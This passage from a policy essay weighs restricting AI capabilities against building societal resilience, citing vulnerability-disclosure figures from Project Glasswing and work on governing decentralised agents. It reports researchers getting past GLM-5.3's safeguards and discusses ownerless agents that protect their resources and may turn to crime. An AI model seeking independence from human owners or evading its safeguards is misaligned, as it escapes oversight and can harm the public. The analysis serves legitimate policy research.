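4. They should therefore do so.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise but released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. A similar group might kill far more if an AI model explained how to design and spread a pathogen. Defence could lag because a virus multiplies faster than scientists can develop a vaccine. Operators of power and water systems also leave known flaws in their software unfixed for years, sometimes because the system can never stop running or because the software's maker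 has gone out of business.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium. They also want developers to guard model weights against theft and build safeguards against malicious use into their services. They favour spreading technologies that mainly help defenders. They would restrict technologies that give attackers the advantage and could cause a catastrophe, but not everything a criminal could use.

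### The argument for preparing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, defend the second approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*:

1. Capabilities will spread whatever governments do, because the methods are widely known and the costs keep falling.
2. Defenders can stop most harm downstream of the model, where an attack meets its target.
3. Restriction concentrates power in a few companies and takes tools away from defenders.
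4. Governments should therefore invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving up a password. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. They also consider restriction brittle, because a country that relies on keeping a model secret has no second line of defence if the weights leak.

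Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, adds a time limit to this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She describes an *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer grows if developers delay releasing open equivalents or if researchers forecast a dangerous capability earlier.

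### Can governments still narrow access?

Toner distinguishes between two targets a policy might have: the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Export controls can limit who reaches the frontier, but the cost of matching any fixed capability soon falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

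Controls on access can only delay the misuse of any given AI capability. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once a capable model runs on local hardware, no cloud company can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Governments can restrict each new capability while it is scarce, as Hendrycks and colleagues could argue, but each restriction would be temporary.

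Kapoor and Narayanan worry about governments that refuse to accept this limit. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue that lasting restriction would require a ban on open-weight models, licences for new releases and limits on who may use closed models. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. The question is fair, but it is not an argument against a short delay, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept can help defenders.

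### Are defenders keeping up?

Computer security offers the best recent evidence on whether defence lags behind attack. Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about defence because automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years. Anyone could download those tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

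AI has continued that trend on a larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks (exploits) without human help. Anthropic itself also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to the *maintainers*, the people, often volunteers, who look after each program. It publishes running totals of this work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the initial figures, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them in November.

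| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Maintainers were patching roughly 100 a month. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of the backlog is false alarms and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, so the real delay would be shorter, although each patch protects only the people who install it.

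VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks "fixed", while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and repaired quietly. Those repairs may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders cannot measure them.

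Attackers have used few of the flaws so far. Of the 93,450 flaws published by early November, VulnCheck traced 442 to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two of those. Most of the flaws may be of little use to criminals, or private reporting may have kept them from criminals for long enough. This low count is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet published.

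### Why repairs take longer than discoveries

People still have to check what the models find. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate findings, only a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. The 94 percent includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer would not fix.

To move faster, Anthropic began offering maintainers free scans in October and sending unchecked results to those who wanted them. Maintainers, who are already short of time, then have to check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller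 search, verifies each flaw before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Newer models may do better.

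Security researchers usually give maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but that time is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to over 1,600 two months later. A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but if they miss it, attackers learn from the publication where to look.

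These figures support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that repairs lag behind discovery, at least in open-source software. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, because maintainers lack people to check and fix flaws, and money can pay for more of them.

### Did the staged release of Mythos buy useful time?

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, and Anthropic gave more organisations access in June. Their head start ended within about five months of the launch, when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

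Z.ai had added safeguards and held back the weights for a time. A researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

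Fasano and colleagues say that the staged release gave defenders a head start, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws in early September, around the time the head start ended (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The delay probably helped large companies that could search their own code, write patches and send them to customers automatically the most. It did less for volunteers, who received the reports without extra staff to deal with them.

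No one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, over a month after its release. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Blanco cites, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and criminals may need more than a month to adopt a new tool.

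Staged release also partly tests the claim that restricting access weakens defenders. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model during the July break-in because closed ones refused to analyse the attack. But Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and small government agencies most need help, and few of them could have used Mythos Preview without hiring specialists. Lack of access to the model was a smaller obstacle for them than lack of staff to act on its findings.

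### Ball's case against banning self-sovereign agents

On Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball applies a version of the second argument to agents that have no owner. He argues that such agents will appear regardless of the law. Customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without supervision, and an agent pursuing any long-term goal has reason to protect the money and computing power it needs. No government can make every AI company train its models well. Some of the resulting agents would do honest work, but a complete ban would deny them legal income and push them towards crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade more harmful. Ball therefore wants to identify the agents and punish only those that break the law.

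One reader replied under the essay that people in the AI industry call the outcome inevitable while they continue to build it. The reply has some merit. Ball shows that agents may soon be able to survive alone and that some people want to release them, so somebody will probably succeed at least once. But the number of agents remains uncertain. Ball thinks there could be anywhere from a few to a vast number, depending partly on how profitable independence is. A ban that made computing harder to buy could reduce that number, even if not to zero.

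The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Drug users buy on a black market because they have no legal substitute for what they want, but someone who wants work from a self-sovereign agent can usually hire an agent with an owner, perhaps one running the same model. And if crime pays these agents better than honest work, as Ball expects, many would commit crimes even where honest work was legal.

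A ban could leave fewer such agents but with a larger share of them criminal, so it could either reduce or increase crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a ban there would be 1,000 agents and 30 percent would commit crimes, making 300 criminals. If a ban left 300 agents and 90 percent of them were criminal, there would be 270 criminals. If it left 500 agents with the same criminal share, there would be 450. Nobody has the data to tell which case is more realistic.

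A cloud company could apply a ban more easily, because it could refuse any customer that was not an identified person or organisation. Under Ball's plan, the company would have to know which ownerless agents had behaved well, but lawful agents would stay visible and have something to lose. The plan depends on a system of identifiers that does not exist, so a government could reasonably ban ownerless agents at first and admit some once it had a working registry.

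### Writing rules into shared protocols

Both a ban and a registry require companies or people to follow instructions. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines what can be done when there is nobody to instruct, and separates two problems. In an *accountability gap*, nobody can identify the person responsible for a system. In an *incapacitation gap*, everyone knows who is responsible, but that person cannot change the system. Tornado Cash had the second problem, because a court could imprison its developer but the program kept running.

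Hu and Rong answer with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A *regulative* rule, such as a speed limit, governs something people could do anyway, so they can break it. A *constitutive* rule defines what counts as doing the thing at all. In chess, for example, moving a rook diagonally does not count as a move. Hu and Rong want rules for decentralised AI to work more like those of chess, by building them into the protocols, or shared technical systems, through which agents act.

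A market for computing power could require an agent to present a valid identifier and a deposit before the market's software matches it with a server. This would keep unregistered agents from getting servers through that market, even if they did not understand or agree with the rule and no official had found their owners.

Such a rule could give great power to whoever writes the software, so Hu and Rong set four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. In the computing market, these would require that the people affected have a say in adopting the rule, that the owner of a wrongly rejected agent can appeal, that outsiders can inspect how the software decides, and that no one company can change the rule to shut out its rivals. A single firm running the market might publish all its code and still fail to meet the other three conditions.

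The bigger difficulty is that an agent can go elsewhere. Programmers can copy an open protocol, remove the rule and start a competing market. A built-in rule is strongest where leaving is hard, as with a payment network that most shops accept, and weakest in software that anyone can quickly modify. Somebody also has to persuade the protocol's builders to include the rule. Hu and Rong acknowledge this, describing their proposal as a shift towards the people who build the system. Those builders are another control point, though there may be fewer people to convince.

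### Combining the two

The two camps disagree less about a short delay than their slogans suggest. Toner supports temporarily holding back new capabilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour spreading technology that mainly helps defenders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed adaptation as a complement to limits on AI.

In a simple model, defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every *m* months, and attackers get the capability after *T* months. The share of flaws still open at that point is (1/2)^(T/m), so a longer delay or faster repair leaves fewer flaws open.

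| | Attackers wait 5 months | Attackers wait 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half repaired every 3 months | 31 percent still open | 10 percent still open |
| Half repaired every 12 months | 75 percent still open | 56 percent still open |

In this model, doubling the delay does exactly as much good as halving the repair time, but governments have more control over repair time. A longer delay depends on foreign developers such as Z.ai, while a government can pay maintainers at home and require utilities to install patches. Neither a longer delay nor faster repair helps a system that nobody ever repairs, such as old equipment whose maker has closed. Its owner would have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

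Biology justifies longer restrictions on access than software does, because the human body can't be patched and one successful attack could spread worldwide. People who favor limiting access and people who favor preparing for harm both support screening DNA orders, which works whether or not the buyer had help from AI. Governments could therefore fund screening without first deciding how dangerous the models are.

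Limiting access and preparing for harm still conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor count wider access to these models as a form of resilience, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, which is hard to do once a model has been published. Toner does not claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

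If a model is dangerous mainly because it can hack, its developer could tie the release of the weights to repairs instead of a date. It might wait until maintainers had patched, say, 80 percent of the serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. Defenders, including hospitals and utilities as well as large technology companies, would need access to the model during that time. The developer would also have to help pay for the repairs. Otherwise, the wait could last for years, and a rival would probably publish first.
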